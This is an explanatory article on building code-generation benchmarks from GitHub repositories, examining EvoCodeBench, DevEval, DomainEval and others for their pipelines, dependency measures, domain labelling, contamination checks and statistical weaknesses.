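# Building code-generation benchmarks from real GitHub repositories: domain coverage, dependency depth and construction pitfalls

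## How a repository becomes a set of test problems

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way to score the answers. Researchers give each problem to an AI model, run the code it returns, and report the share of problems it solved. Many current benchmarks take their problems from GitHub, a website that hosts millions of software projects. Each project has a repository, which contains its files and the recorded history of their changes. Turning repositories into problems involves a long series of choices, and each one removes some kinds of code from the test.

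### From hand-written puzzles to real projects

The usual starting point is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it alongside Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a docstring, a comment at the head of the function describing what it does. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether it works. A typical problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list.

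People wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand because Codex was trained on code from 54 million GitHub repositories, and that code might have included solutions to problems copied from the web. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Frontier models now solve 95% or more, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the remaining errors mostly to noise in the dataset, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best models. It also never resembled ordinary programming very closely. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of Python and Java and found that more than 70% of the functions use something beyond the language's built-in features and standard library, which no function in HumanEval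 does.

Benchmark builders therefore returned to GitHub repositories, which HumanEval's creators had avoided, and again took on the risk of leaked answers. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks and counted 35 new project-level benchmarks in 2024 and 97 in 2025.

### The pipeline, and what drops out of it

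The first step is choosing repositories, since most of GitHub is unsuitable. *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* (2014) found that most projects were personal and inactive. In *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects* (2017), Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues trained classifiers to identify projects that follow proper engineering practice. According to *PHANTOM* (2019), the most accurate classifier identified only about 24% of repositories as such projects.

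The star count, the number of GitHub users who have publicly bookmarked a project, is an easy proxy for project quality. On 200 repositories of known quality, Munaiah and colleagues found that a threshold of ten stars had 97% precision and 32% recall. Nearly all the projects it selected were properly engineered, but it missed about two thirds of the properly engineered projects. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) acknowledges that stars are a poor proxy for quality but uses the ten-star threshold to keep the work manageable.

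Benchmark builders usually also select repositories by licence, date and tests. They exclude projects without a suitable licence because they may not republish the code. A date limit excludes older, often more mature software, and requiring existing tests excludes code that its developers never tested.

The builder next collects candidate problems, which are either functions or merged changes (edits that a project's maintainers accepted). For a merged change, the code before the edit becomes the starting point, and the edit becomes the reference solution, meaning the original human-written answer. The tests that came with the edit become the hidden tests, which the model does not see and which are used to check its answer. *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* found that almost 40% of pull requests, GitHub's term for proposed changes, did not appear as merged although maintainers had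 merged them. A builder who selects only pull requests labeled as merged will therefore miss these changes.

When the problems are built from functions, which functions get discarded depends on what a builder can conveniently test. Chen and colleagues also mined repositories, though for training problems rather than for HumanEval. They recorded the inputs and outputs of functions while projects ran their own tests. They kept about 40,000 out of millions of potential functions, because many functions do not take an input and return an output, and many of the objects involved could not be saved and reloaded elsewhere.

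The project must then install and run in an environment that other researchers can reproduce. Jain, Shetty and colleagues (2024) built *R2E*, a system that turns repositories into test environments. They got 429 Python repositories working in a single software image of more than 400 gigabytes, setting some of them up partly by hand, and excluded functions that depend on graphics processors or cloud services. Yu and colleagues required every Java project to run under Java 17. This step excludes most software that needs unusual hardware or old tools.

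Low-coverage tests leave part of the requested behaviour unchecked, so incomplete code can pass. Yu and colleagues first ran each project's own tests and measured branch coverage, the share of a function's alternative paths that the tests execute. Where coverage was below 100%, the first author wrote more tests. They then traced which of the old and new tests reach each function, so that they could grade an answer without running the project's whole suite. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, 82.5% of the benchmarks did not consider coverage at all.

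Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the tests. Each test runs the original function and the new one on the same inputs and compares the results, so the model doesn't have to predict the correct output. This produced working tests for 52% of functions whose dependencies were all in one file, but only 35% of functions that depended on other files. Dropping the functions without working tests therefore removes a larger share of the cross-file tasks, which are a large part of the reason for using repositories.

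A project's own tests can also be too strict, rejecting working code over details the task description never states. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing whole programs, points out that developers write tests to maintain one particular codebase. Such tests may call private helpers that a correct rewrite has no reason to contain. The risk is smaller when the task is one function with a fixed name and inputs, and grows as more of the design is left to the model.

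A problem's description is usually the function's docstring, which leaves out undocumented functions. CoderEval also excludes functions without an English comment. Developers write docstrings for colleagues who can see the rest of the project. Yu and colleagues found that some docstrings explained internal logic and others gave warnings about use, so they had 13 experienced engineers write a second version of each. A description is underspecified if it omits behaviour that the hidden tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer.

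Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, read 3,566 descriptions from nine benchmarks and found some flaw in 82% of them. Most of the flaws concerned formatting, naming or spelling, and the reviewers marked only 124 descriptions as unclear. But underspecification usually comes to light when descriptions are checked line by line against the tests, which the reviewers did not do.

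The last step is filtering for quality. Chen and colleagues let Codex attempt each mined problem 100 times and dropped any it never solved as "either ambiguous or too difficult". This rule does not distinguish broken problems from hard ones. Yu and colleagues kept only functions with fewer than ten references to outside code, reasoning that a problem no model can solve is unsuitable for a benchmark. Both rules make a dataset's contents depend on what models could do that year. Jain and colleagues removed functions with peculiar corner cases that a simple docstring could not convey. Of the 9,825 candidate functions from their 429 repositories, 246 (2.5%) remained at the end as tasks, drawn from 137 repositories.

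### Grading and pass@k

To grade an answer, the benchmark's software replaces the original code with the model's and runs the hidden tests. Earlier work often compared the text of the two programs instead. Chen and colleagues showed that this is misleading, because wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap.

The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Since models give different answers on different runs, researchers generate *n* attempts per task, where *n* is at least *k*, count the number *c* that pass every test, and compute

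$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of *k* attempts that contain no correct attempt. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that chance over tasks.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 from the observed success rate of 0.30, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83. This method treats the five draws as if the same attempt could be chosen twice, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

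A model can have a high pass@5 but a mediocre pass@1. If it solves half the tasks every time and the rest never, both scores are 50%. If it solves every task on 5 of 10 attempts, pass@1 is still 50% but pass@5 is above 99%. Single runs are also noisy, and about two thirds of the benchmarks that Cao and colleagues surveyed reported only one run.

### Three ways to describe a dependency

A dependency is a function, class or variable defined elsewhere that the target code uses. Take an invented program for a lending library, in which the model's task is to write `fine`:

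```python
# calendar_rules.py
from datetime import timedelta

def is_holiday(day):
    return (day.month, day.day) in {(1, 1), (12, 25)}

def next_open_day(day):
    while is_holiday(day):
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return day

# loans.py
from calendar_rules import next_open_day

DAILY_RATE = 0.20

class Loan:
    def days_late(self, day):
        return max(0, (day - self.due).days)

    def fine(self, today):
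        day = next_open_day(today)
        return self.days_late(day) * DAILY_RATE
```

Dependencies can be classified by where they are defined. `fine` uses `days_late` from its own class, `DAILY_RATE` from its own file and `next_open_day` from another file. The last is a cross-file dependency. The mix varies a good deal between benchmarks. *DevEval* (2024) reports that 30% of its dependencies are cross-file, compared with 19% in CoderEval.

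CoderEval classifies functions into six levels by how much surrounding code they need to run. A function belongs to the outermost level it depends on.

| Level | What the function needs | A version of `fine` at this level |
|---|---|---|
| self-contained | built-in features only | multiplies a given number of days by 0.20 |
| slib-runnable | the standard library | works out the days with `datetime` |
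| plib-runnable | public packages that anyone can install | looks up holidays in such a package |
| class-runnable | other code in its class | calls `days_late` |
| file-runnable | other code in its file | also reads `DAILY_RATE` |
| project-runnable | other files in the project | also calls `next_open_day` |

As printed, `fine` is project-runnable. Yu and colleagues call the first two levels standalone. In their 2023 experiment, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had a pass@1 of 35.9% on standalone Python functions and 15.5% on the others. Part of that gap comes from guesswork, because the models received only the target function's description, name and inputs, so a model would have to guess that `next_open_day` exists. The levels are not in order of difficulty, since ChatGPT did better on file-runnable functions (21.0%) than on class-runnable ones (8.7%).

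Dependency depth, which neither scheme measures, is the number of levels in the chain from a function down to helpers that call no further helpers. The function `fine` calls `next_open_day`, which calls `is_holiday`, which calls no other helper, so the depth is three if `fine` itself counts as a level. If `next_open_day` contained the holiday check directly, the depth would be two, but the CoderEval level would stay the same. Depth matters most when the model has to write the helpers as well. When the helpers are already in place, the model mainly needs information about what `next_open_day` returns.

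Plain counts need the same care. `fine` has three direct dependencies, but four if indirect ones such as `is_holiday` count too.

### Domains

A task's domain is the subject area it belongs to, such as databases, networking or cryptography. There is no standard list of domains. Yu and colleagues used the 14 most frequent project tags on GitHub, which include subjects ("music", "chat"), a data format ("json") and the names of particular code libraries ("gson", "log4j"). Ding and colleagues sorted their 186 tasks into 13 functional categories, ranging from 28 tasks on parsers and languages to 6 on security and cryptography. In a category of six tasks, solving one more raises a model's score by almost 17 percentage points, so a benchmark that covers many domains can still provide little information about a model's performance in any one of them.

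### Contamination and the price of popularity

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. When it occurs, readers may mistake recall for skill. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training collections and that models score higher on the overlapping part. Cao and colleagues found that 79.8% of the benchmarks they surveyed did not address contamination.

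It is harder to establish how much memorization distorts a given score. Ding and colleagues had 13 models rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, without internet access, and measured the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code that also appeared in the original. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 projects each, while eight of the other models never did. High overlap did not reliably help these three models. Their success rates on the high-overlap projects differed from their rates on the rest by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 percentage points respectively, and in groups this small a few projects account for the whole difference. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) also found little advantage from memorization on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data.

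The most common way to avoid testing a model on code it has already seen is to use only code newer than its training data. Jain and colleagues took repositories created after July 2022, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mind, but this protection ends once newer models train on code from after that date. Yu and colleagues rewrote the problem descriptions, which gives longer-lasting but only partial protection because the reference solutions stay public. Their rewritten Python docstrings also remained fairly close to the originals.

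Raising the star threshold for repositories improves a benchmark's tasks but also increases the risk that a model has seen their code in training. Popular projects tend to have the documentation, tests and careful review that a benchmark needs, but people also copy their code into other repositories and quote it in tutorials, so a model is likely to have been trained on the same code many times.

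The size of the effect is uncertain. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to choose the code a model sees when it fixes a bug, used a repository's GitHub stars as a rough stand-in for memorization and found almost no correlation between stars and the improvement it measured. But all the repositories in that experiment were popular Python projects, so the comparison could not detect contamination they all shared.

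## EvoCodeBench: matching the profile of 500 repositories

In *EvoCodeBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed an automatic pipeline that would build a fresh set of tasks from new repositories about every six months, so that a date limit would stay effective as new models appear. They also wanted the tasks to use dependencies the way real Python code does, and to show which models do well in which domains. The first release, EvoCodeBench-2403, has 275 Python tasks from 25 repositories created between October 2023 and March 2024.

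EvoCodeBench takes its profile of real Python code from *DevEval*, an earlier and larger benchmark by largely the same group at Peking University and Alibaba.

### DevEval and its 500 repositories

The *DevEval* team selected the top 50 repositories under each of the ten most popular topics on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, keeping only projects with an open-source licence and unit tests. They downloaded the releases current in November 2023. In these 500 projects, 27% of functions are standalone, meaning here that they use only built-in features and public libraries. CoderEval's narrower definition excludes functions that need installed packages. The *DevEval* team reports an average of 3.22 dependencies.

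The same projects supplied DevEval's tasks, and very few functions survived the selection.

| Step | Functions left |
|---|---|
| non-trivial functions in the 500 projects | 590,365 |
| functions with working tests | 3,764 |
| functions with usable hand-made annotations | 2,846 |
| functions chosen to match the profile | 1,874 |

Each test had to accept the reference solution and reject wrong programs. Thirteen developers then spent about 674 person-hours writing the descriptions, and labelled each function's dependencies by hand. The last step discarded 972 annotated functions, about a third, to make the mix of functions match that of the 500 projects.

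### The four stages of EvoCodeBench

Li and colleagues automated most of this work so that they could repeat it with little effort. In the first stage, they collect Python repositories from GitHub that are less than six months old and have more than 50 stars, a permissive licence and unit tests. They exclude malicious projects and forks, which are copies of other repositories. They then extract the functions and drop trivial ones, such as those that are empty or only initialize an object.

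In the second stage, the pipeline finds the tests in the repository that call each function, installs the packages the project needs and runs the tests. It discards functions that have no runnable test. The final tasks average six tests each.

In the third step, annotation, a parser, which analyses code without running it, extracts each function's signature (its name and inputs) and dependencies. A November 2023 version of GPT-4, which the team calls gpt-4, reads the reference solution, describes what the function does, takes in and returns, and assigns the domain.

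To check gpt-4's descriptions, the team paid five developers to write their own for all 275 functions and another five to compare the two sets. The judges preferred gpt-4's description 30 times and the human one 9 times, and called the other 236 pairs a tie. Gpt-4's descriptions took 69 minutes and cost $3.11, while the developers' took 23 hours and cost $172.50. Some of gpt-4's losing descriptions left out necessary details, such as the value of a setting.

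The judges did not see the hidden tests, so this check would miss many underspecified descriptions. The team also evaluated the same version of gpt-4 that had written the descriptions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

In the fourth stage, the team randomly samples the remaining functions, keeping as many as possible while trying to match the 500 projects' share of standalone functions and average dependency count. In EvoCodeBench-2403, 27% of functions are standalone, the same share as in the 500 projects, and the average dependency count is 3.46, against a target of 3.22.

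### Whether matching averages makes a sample representative

The matching corrects a fault in earlier benchmarks, whose tasks have too few dependencies. Li and colleagues count an average of only 1.73 even in CoderEval's Python tasks. But a sample can match a population on two statistics and still differ from it in most other ways.

The second number, the average number of dependencies, seems to exclude standalone functions. *DevEval* contains 4,672 dependencies. Dividing by all 1,874 tasks gives 2.49, while dividing by the roughly 1,368 tasks that are not standalone gives 3.41, the figure the team reports. We cannot confirm this for the 500 projects from the published totals, because the team gives about 3 million dependencies in one place and a breakdown by type that adds up to 2.1 million in another.

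An average of 3.46 dependencies per function could come from functions that nearly all have three or four, or from many functions with one and a few with twenty. The average also doesn't measure dependency depth. DevEval compares where dependencies are defined in its benchmark and in the 500 projects. In the benchmark, 38% are in the same class, 32% in the same file and 30% in another file, close to the 42%, 29% and 30% in the projects. EvoCodeBench gives no such breakdown.

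Two sets of repositories can match on some averages and still differ in size. The 500 projects average 46,313 lines of code. The 25 repositories in EvoCodeBench average about 28,000 lines of Python, based on the sizes Li and colleagues list, and 13 of them have fewer than 12,000. The smallest, microsearch, has 231.

The tasks are also unevenly spread across these repositories. Two of them, litdata with 59 tasks and camp_zipnerf with 54, supply 41% of the benchmark, while twelve others supply 22 tasks between them. Tasks from one project share its conventions and helper functions, so a model that gets litdata's conventions wrong could fail many of the litdata tasks for the same reason. The 275 tasks therefore provide less independent information than tasks from 275 different projects would.

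The test requirement is probably the largest source of bias. In DevEval, only 0.6% of the non-trivial functions had working tests, and those functions are unlikely to be typical, since developers tend to test code whose results are easy to check. Choosing the right share of standalone functions afterwards doesn't restore the kinds of code this requirement excluded.

The 500 projects are popular published packages, with 50 from each topic regardless of the topic's size. Matching them more closely would make EvoCodeBench more like well-known open-source libraries, which may not be much like the private code that most professional programmers work on.

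### Ten domains from PyPI

For the domain list, Li and colleagues counted PyPI's highly starred repositories by subject and kept the ten subjects with the most. The list therefore reflects what is popular among open-source Python developers. (DomainEval and DomainCodeBench chose their domains in other ways.)

The team then gave gpt-4 each function's code with the ten names and a few examples of each, and told it to output the most relevant name. The table gives shortened versions of those examples. Its last column converts gpt-4's percentages into numbers of tasks, for the setting in which gpt-4 saw the code above the missing function.

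| Domain | Examples in the labelling prompt | Tasks | Solved by gpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Engineering | AI, machine learning, scientific computing | 120 | 14 |
| Software Development | build tools, compilers, debuggers | 50 | 6 |
| Multimedia | audio, graphics, video, 3D objects | 32 | 8 |
| Database | database engines, servers, management | 18 | 7 |
| System | file systems, operating systems | 17 | 6 |
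| Internet | FTP, HTTP, web services | 15 | 3 |
| Text Processing | markup languages, text analysis | 12 | 2 |
| Communications | email, chat, file sharing | 8 | not given |
| Utilities | compression, logging, testing | 2 | not given |
| Security | cryptography, digital signatures | 1 | not given |

The model saw only the function, so each label describes the function and not the project around it. A logging helper in a machine-learning library could reasonably count as Utilities. Li and colleagues write that they excluded functions that fit none of the ten domains, but the prompt did not include "none of these" as an option.

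Five developers also assigned labels by hand, and the judges called 268 of the 275 comparisons a tie. A tie meant that both labels seemed reasonable, even if they differed. The reported quality figure of 98.5% therefore shows that gpt-4's labels are plausible, but not how often a person would have picked the same ones.

Scientific Engineering holds 44% of the tasks, and the date limit is a likely cause. Many of the Python projects that attracted attention in the winter of 2023–24 were about AI, judging by names in the list such as AutoRAG and stable-diffusion-webui-forge. The imbalance also lowers gpt-4's overall score. The model solved 17.45% of all tasks but only 11.67% of those in Scientific Engineering. Weighting the seven domains with at least ten tasks equally gives a score of 22.8%.

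### Recall@k: did the model use the right helpers?

Besides pass@k, both benchmarks report Recall@k, which measures how many of the reference solution's dependencies also appear in the model's code. The model writes *k* programs for a task. If *R* is the set of dependencies in the reference solution and *P*ᵢ the set in the model's *i*-th program, then

$$\text{Recall@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\max_{1 \le i \le k} \frac{|R \cap P_i|}{|R|}\right]$$

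The fraction is the share of reference dependencies that one program uses. The formula takes the highest fraction among the *k* programs for each task, then averages over tasks. In the library example, the reference version of `fine` uses `days_late`, `DAILY_RATE` and `next_open_day`. A program that uses only the first two, and so ignores holidays, has a recall of 2/3. Recall is undefined for a standalone function because it has no dependencies, which makes the denominator zero.

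Names alone are not enough for this comparison, because a repository may contain many functions called `close`. CoderEval recorded only names, while DevEval and EvoCodeBench record the full path, including the file and the class.

Code with high recall can still be wrong. When the models saw the code above the function, DeepSeek Coder 33B, an openly available model, had a Recall@1 of 66.90% and gpt-4 had 63.49%, but gpt-4 solved more tasks (17.45% against 14.18%). A correct program can also have low recall if it uses different helpers. Recall is more useful for diagnosis, since it helps to distinguish a model that never found `next_open_day` from one that called it wrongly.

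The parser introduces a small error because it can miss Python dependencies that are determined only when the program runs. In an April 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues compared the parser's output with human annotations on 50 programs and found a difference of 0.16 in Recall@1, while the average difference between models was 7.77.

### Domain scores that rest on one task

To compare models within a domain, Li and colleagues define the Domain-Specific Improvement (DSI). With *N* models, and with *P*ᵢ now standing for model *i*'s pass@1 in the domain,

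$$\text{DSI}_i = \frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{P_i - P_j}{P_i}$$

A model's DSI in a domain is its average lead over the other models, as a percentage of its own score. EvoCodeBench calls the domain a "comfort domain" for that model if the DSI is above 10%, and a "strange domain" if it is below −10%.

In the Database domain, three of the eight models scored 38.89% and five scored 33.33%, which means the leaders solved 7 of the 18 tasks and the others solved 6. Each leader is ahead of five models by (7 − 6)/7, or 14.3%, and tied with the other two. Averaged over all seven rivals, this one-task lead gives a DSI of 10.2%, just enough to make Database a comfort domain for the leaders.

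Eighteen tasks are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from few trials, is 20% to 61% for 7 successes in 18 and 16% to 56% for 6 in 18.

Since all the models attempted the same tasks, a better way to compare two models is to look only at the tasks that one solved and the other did not. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any such task. One or the other would win all five out of five by chance 6.3% of the time, and all six out of six 3.1% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks, or 33 percentage points. If each model had a separate set of tasks, it would take about 1,170 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 38.89% and 33.33%, though a shared set could be smaller.

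The same problem affects the paper's finding that gpt-4 is weak in the Internet domain. It solved 3 of 15 tasks there, while six of the other models solved 4 each, so its DSI is about −29%. Li and colleagues suggest that gpt-4's training data contained fewer Internet repositories, but a difference of one task could easily be due to chance.

The formula is also undefined for a model that solved nothing, because it divides by the model's own score. In Text Processing, gpt-4 solved 2 of 12 tasks and the other seven models solved none. The paper gives each of those seven a DSI of −100, which the formula cannot produce. The same division makes gains and losses unequal. If one model scores 7 and another scores 6, the first leads by 14.3% but the second trails by 16.7%.

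The published figures are also inconsistent about which model did better. StarCoder 2 is openly available in 7-billion and 15-billion-parameter versions. In the table of Database scores, the larger version solved 7 tasks and the smaller solved 6, but in the table of DSI values, the smaller version has the higher score. The scores and DSI values conflict in the same way in all four domains where the two versions performed differently.

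A likely explanation is in the April preprint, where the overall scores for the two sizes are reversed when the models see surrounding code. In the setting used for the domain scores, the smaller model gets 13.82% and the larger one 13.45%. The team probably corrected or swapped these columns in the later version without updating the DSI table. The claim that the 15-billion model does unexpectedly well in Database therefore depends on which version is right, and also on the result of one task.

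### What the surrounding file adds

The 500 repositories average 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than any tested model could accept. Li and colleagues therefore tested three smaller prompts, as the DevEval team had done. All three contain the description and the signature. The table gives gpt-4's pass@1 from 2024.

| Code that gpt-4 also saw | EvoCodeBench | DevEval |
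|---|---|---|
| none | 7.27% | 17.40% |
| the file above the missing function | 17.45% | 47.44% |
| the file above and below it | 20.73% | 53.04% |

On EvoCodeBench these scores correspond to 20, 48 and 57 solved tasks out of 275, so the gains over no context are 140% and 185%. Li and colleagues report gains of 104% and 152% in their text, but these figures do not match their table. The effect is large either way, and it is measured on many more tasks than any domain comparison.

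One of their examples, a task to clean up a program's cache directories, shows how the context helps. Without context, gpt-4 used a nonexistent attribute, `cache_directories`. When it could see the file, it called `_get_cache_data_dir`, a function defined earlier in the file, and passed.

Part of the improvement on cross-file dependencies may come from copying. In the preprint, Li and colleagues found that models copied calls to other files from neighbouring functions, sometimes with arguments that did not suit the new function. Such copying raises recall but does not necessarily produce working code.

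All three settings hid the definitions in other files. The team examined 50 of gpt-4's failures in the setting that included the code above and below, and attributed 29 to faulty logic, 20 to context missing from the prompt and one to a vague description. The 20.73% therefore reflects missing context as well as programming skill.

EvoCodeBench also reports an experiment in which the models were shown five functions from the repository with names similar to the target's. This raised gpt-4's score from 8.31% to 12.29%. The experiment probably used a different set of tasks from the main table, which lists 7.27% for the same setting, because no whole number of solved tasks out of 275 gives 8.31%.

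### Testing for leaked answers

Li and colleagues checked for contamination with CDD, a detector that some of them had published earlier in 2024. CDD examines the distribution of a model's outputs and needs no access to the training data. The tester generates many answers to the same task with some randomness and one answer without it, and CDD counts the edits needed to turn each random answer into the fixed one. The random answers usually vary unless the model has memorized a solution, which it then tends to repeat almost word for word. If enough of the answers are nearly identical, CDD marks the task as leaked.

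The paper's headline result is a fall in the leak rate from 41.47% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval to 2.18% for gpt-4 on EvoCodeBench. This comparison changes the model as well as the benchmark. For GPT-3.5 on both benchmarks, the rate falls from 41.47% to 1.75%, which is slightly more favourable to EvoCodeBench than the published comparison.

Memorization may not explain the whole difference. A model can also give nearly identical answers when a problem is easy and has one obvious solution. HumanEval has many short, easy problems, which may account for some of its 41.47%.

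A repository's creation date also doesn't reliably show how old its code is. The repository stable-diffusion-webui-forge was created on 14 January 2024 and had 210,946 lines of Python when the team collected it, by March at the latest. That much code is unlikely to have been written in under three months, so much of it was probably public earlier under another name. Only three tasks come from this repository, but others may also contain code older than their creation dates.

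Li and colleagues also point out that gpt-4's best score was 53.04% on DevEval and only 20.73% on EvoCodeBench, and suggest that earlier benchmarks may have leaked. But the benchmarks differ in other ways that could lower the score. EvoCodeBench has machine-written descriptions, and nearly half its tasks are in Scientific Engineering, where gpt-4 did worst.

The *DevEval* team's own test provides evidence against leakage, but this evidence is also weak. The team split its repositories into those released before and after each model, and found that pass@1 differed by about 0.36 points on average, compared with 5.15 points between models. The team does not report the size of the groups. It also downloaded the repositories in November 2023, and Li and colleagues date the release of StarCoder 2 to December 2023, so the later group should have been empty for that model.

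### The missing updates and later scores

The first release protected against contamination only for models trained on data from before October 2023, so models trained on later data would need new versions. Li and colleagues gave EvoCodeBench-2409 as an example of a future version. In April 2025, the team's Hugging Face page for *EvoCodeBench* still listed only EvoCodeBench-2403, the March 2024 version. A comparison table in *RealBench* (2026), a later benchmark, also lists that version, with 275 tasks. The six-monthly updates do not seem to have appeared, although other groups have since automated the collection of fresh tasks from bug reports, as with SWE-rebench. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced an unrelated benchmark, also called *EvoCodeBench*, which tests coding systems that improve their answers over several attempts, and its scores are not comparable.

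Researchers still use DevEval, mostly to test methods of finding relevant code in a repository, but they have had to repair it. *RepoScope* (2025) removed 132 of the 1,874 tasks because the reference solution failed its own tests or the recorded line numbers were wrong. On the remaining 1,742, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 41.56% and DeepSeek-V3 35.82%. *TICoder* (2026) used 1,825 tasks and reached 43.29% with DeepSeek-V3, but its prompts included test cases. Removing the tests from the final prompt lowered its score with GPT-4o mini from 31.01% to 27.78%. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also used 1,825 tasks and reached 17.27% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

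All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The scores are also lower than the 53.04% that gpt-4 reached in 2024, probably because of the prompts. *DevEval* gave gpt-4 the file around the missing function, whereas *RepoScope* and *TICoder* supplied selected pieces of the repository.

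## DomainEval and DomainCodeBench: two ways of choosing domains

EvoCodeBench labelled its tasks by domain after collecting them, which left three of its ten domains with fewer than ten tasks. DomainEval and DomainCodeBench chose their domains first and then looked for repositories to fill them. Most of DomainEval's tasks still come from one domain, while DomainCodeBench has the same number in every domain. DomainEval grades answers with tests, but DomainCodeBench ran none.

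### DomainEval: six domains, assigned by repository

In *DOMAINEVAL*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) based their six domains on those of BigCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark of how well models use Python libraries. They chose Python repositories that they considered representative, looking for at least 100 stars. They assigned each repository to a domain using its GitHub topic labels and its README, the file that introduces a project. Each function was given the domain of its repository.

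The last column of the table averages pass@1 over the 12 models that the team tested in 2024.

| Domain | Repositories | Examples | Tasks | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 15 | numpy, pandas, sympy | 1,705 | 82.44% |
| Network | 11 | django, requests, scrapy | 256 | 61.56% |
| Basic | 12 | arrow, khal, setuptools | 107 | 59.27% |
| Visualization | 18 | matplotlib, seaborn, Pillow | 186 | 46.69% |
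| System | 16 | psutil, poetry, openpyxl | 100 | 37.50% |
| Cryptography | 19 | cryptography, pycryptodome, freqtrade | 100 | 33.08% |

Some of the repository labels are doubtful. Freqtrade, listed under Cryptography, is a program for trading cryptocurrencies. The System domain includes openpyxl, which reads and writes spreadsheets, and pandapower, which models electrical grids.

Even a label that suits the repository may not suit every function in it. Django's `format_html` is labeled Network because Django is a web framework, but the function only assembles text. `BinaryMatrixRank` is labeled Cryptography but is a matrix calculation.

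### Tracing a test back to its function

Grading an answer requires knowing which tests belong to which function. Zhu and colleagues match them by starting from the tests. Their program parses every Python file and treats a piece of code as a test if its name contains "test" and its body contains an assertion, a statement that raises an error when a condition is false. It then lists the functions that the test calls. If a function is in another file, the program follows the import statements until it finds the definition. Each function it finds becomes a candidate task, and all the tests that call it become its hidden tests.

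Suppose the lending library's developers had written this test:

```python
from datetime import date
from calendar_rules import is_holiday, next_open_day

def test_skips_christmas():
    day = next_open_day(date(2026, 12, 25))
    assert not is_holiday(day)
```

The tracing program would find two calls to the project's own functions and attach the test to both. But the developers meant to test `next_open_day`, and used `is_holiday` only to check the result. As a test of `is_holiday` it is nearly useless, because a version that always returns `False` would pass. (DomainEval's length filter would drop this particular function, but longer helpers can get through.)

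In *TCTracer*, White and Krinke (2022) studied this problem in Java. Human judges decided which functions each sampled test from four projects was meant to check. The median was one function per test and the average was 1.66, although tests often call many others for setup or to inspect the result. White and Krinke therefore reject linking a test to everything it runs. DomainEval links a test only to the calls written in the test itself, but these can also include functions the test isn't meant to check.

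The alternatives also make mistakes. Matching a test to a function with the same name was always right in White and Krinke's sample but found only 11% of the true links. Choosing the last function called before an assertion found 62% of them, and 63% of the links it proposed were correct. This method would have chosen `is_holiday` in the example above. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a 2025 survey, describes a newer method that combines a trained language model with rules, but still calls the area under-explored.

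Some of DomainEval's tasks seem to be test helpers. Zhu and colleagues print `free_physmem` as a typical function of its domain. It reads memory figures from the Linux command `free` and imports the code that runs the command from `psutil.tests`, so psutil's developers probably wrote it to help test their library. The Cryptography examples include `load_rsa_nist_vectors` and `load_cryptrec_vectors`. Judging by their names, these functions read published test data and don't encrypt anything.

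DomainEval has 5,892 tests, an average of 2.4 per task, compared with six per task in EvoCodeBench. DomainEval reports no coverage figures, so it is unclear how many of its tasks have low-coverage tests.

### What the filters remove

A candidate must pass three filters. First, the reference solution must run with its tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and contain no banned keywords. Second, it must be significant, which rules out functions that only initialize an object. Third, it must be 3 to 100 lines long. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many functions each filter removed, so readers can only infer how the filters affected each domain.

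The keyword list probably distorts the domains the most. In the 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues list 36 banned strings, meant to stop the code from damaging the machine that runs it. Some match code that deletes files or kills processes, but the list also contains `open(`, `.read(`, `.write(`, `.load(`, `os.path.` and `os.listdir(`, which excludes most functions that work with files.

The System domain is likely to lose the most functions, because much of system programming involves files. Network code also loses functions, since Python programs often use `.read(` to get a server's reply, and a plain text search for `open(` would also match `urlopen(`, a common way to fetch a web page. Cryptography loses functions that load keys from disk. Computation probably loses the least, because a function like `median` takes numbers and returns a number. The ban can also easily miss indirect calls.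 For example, `free_physmem` passes because it runs a system command through a helper called `sh`.

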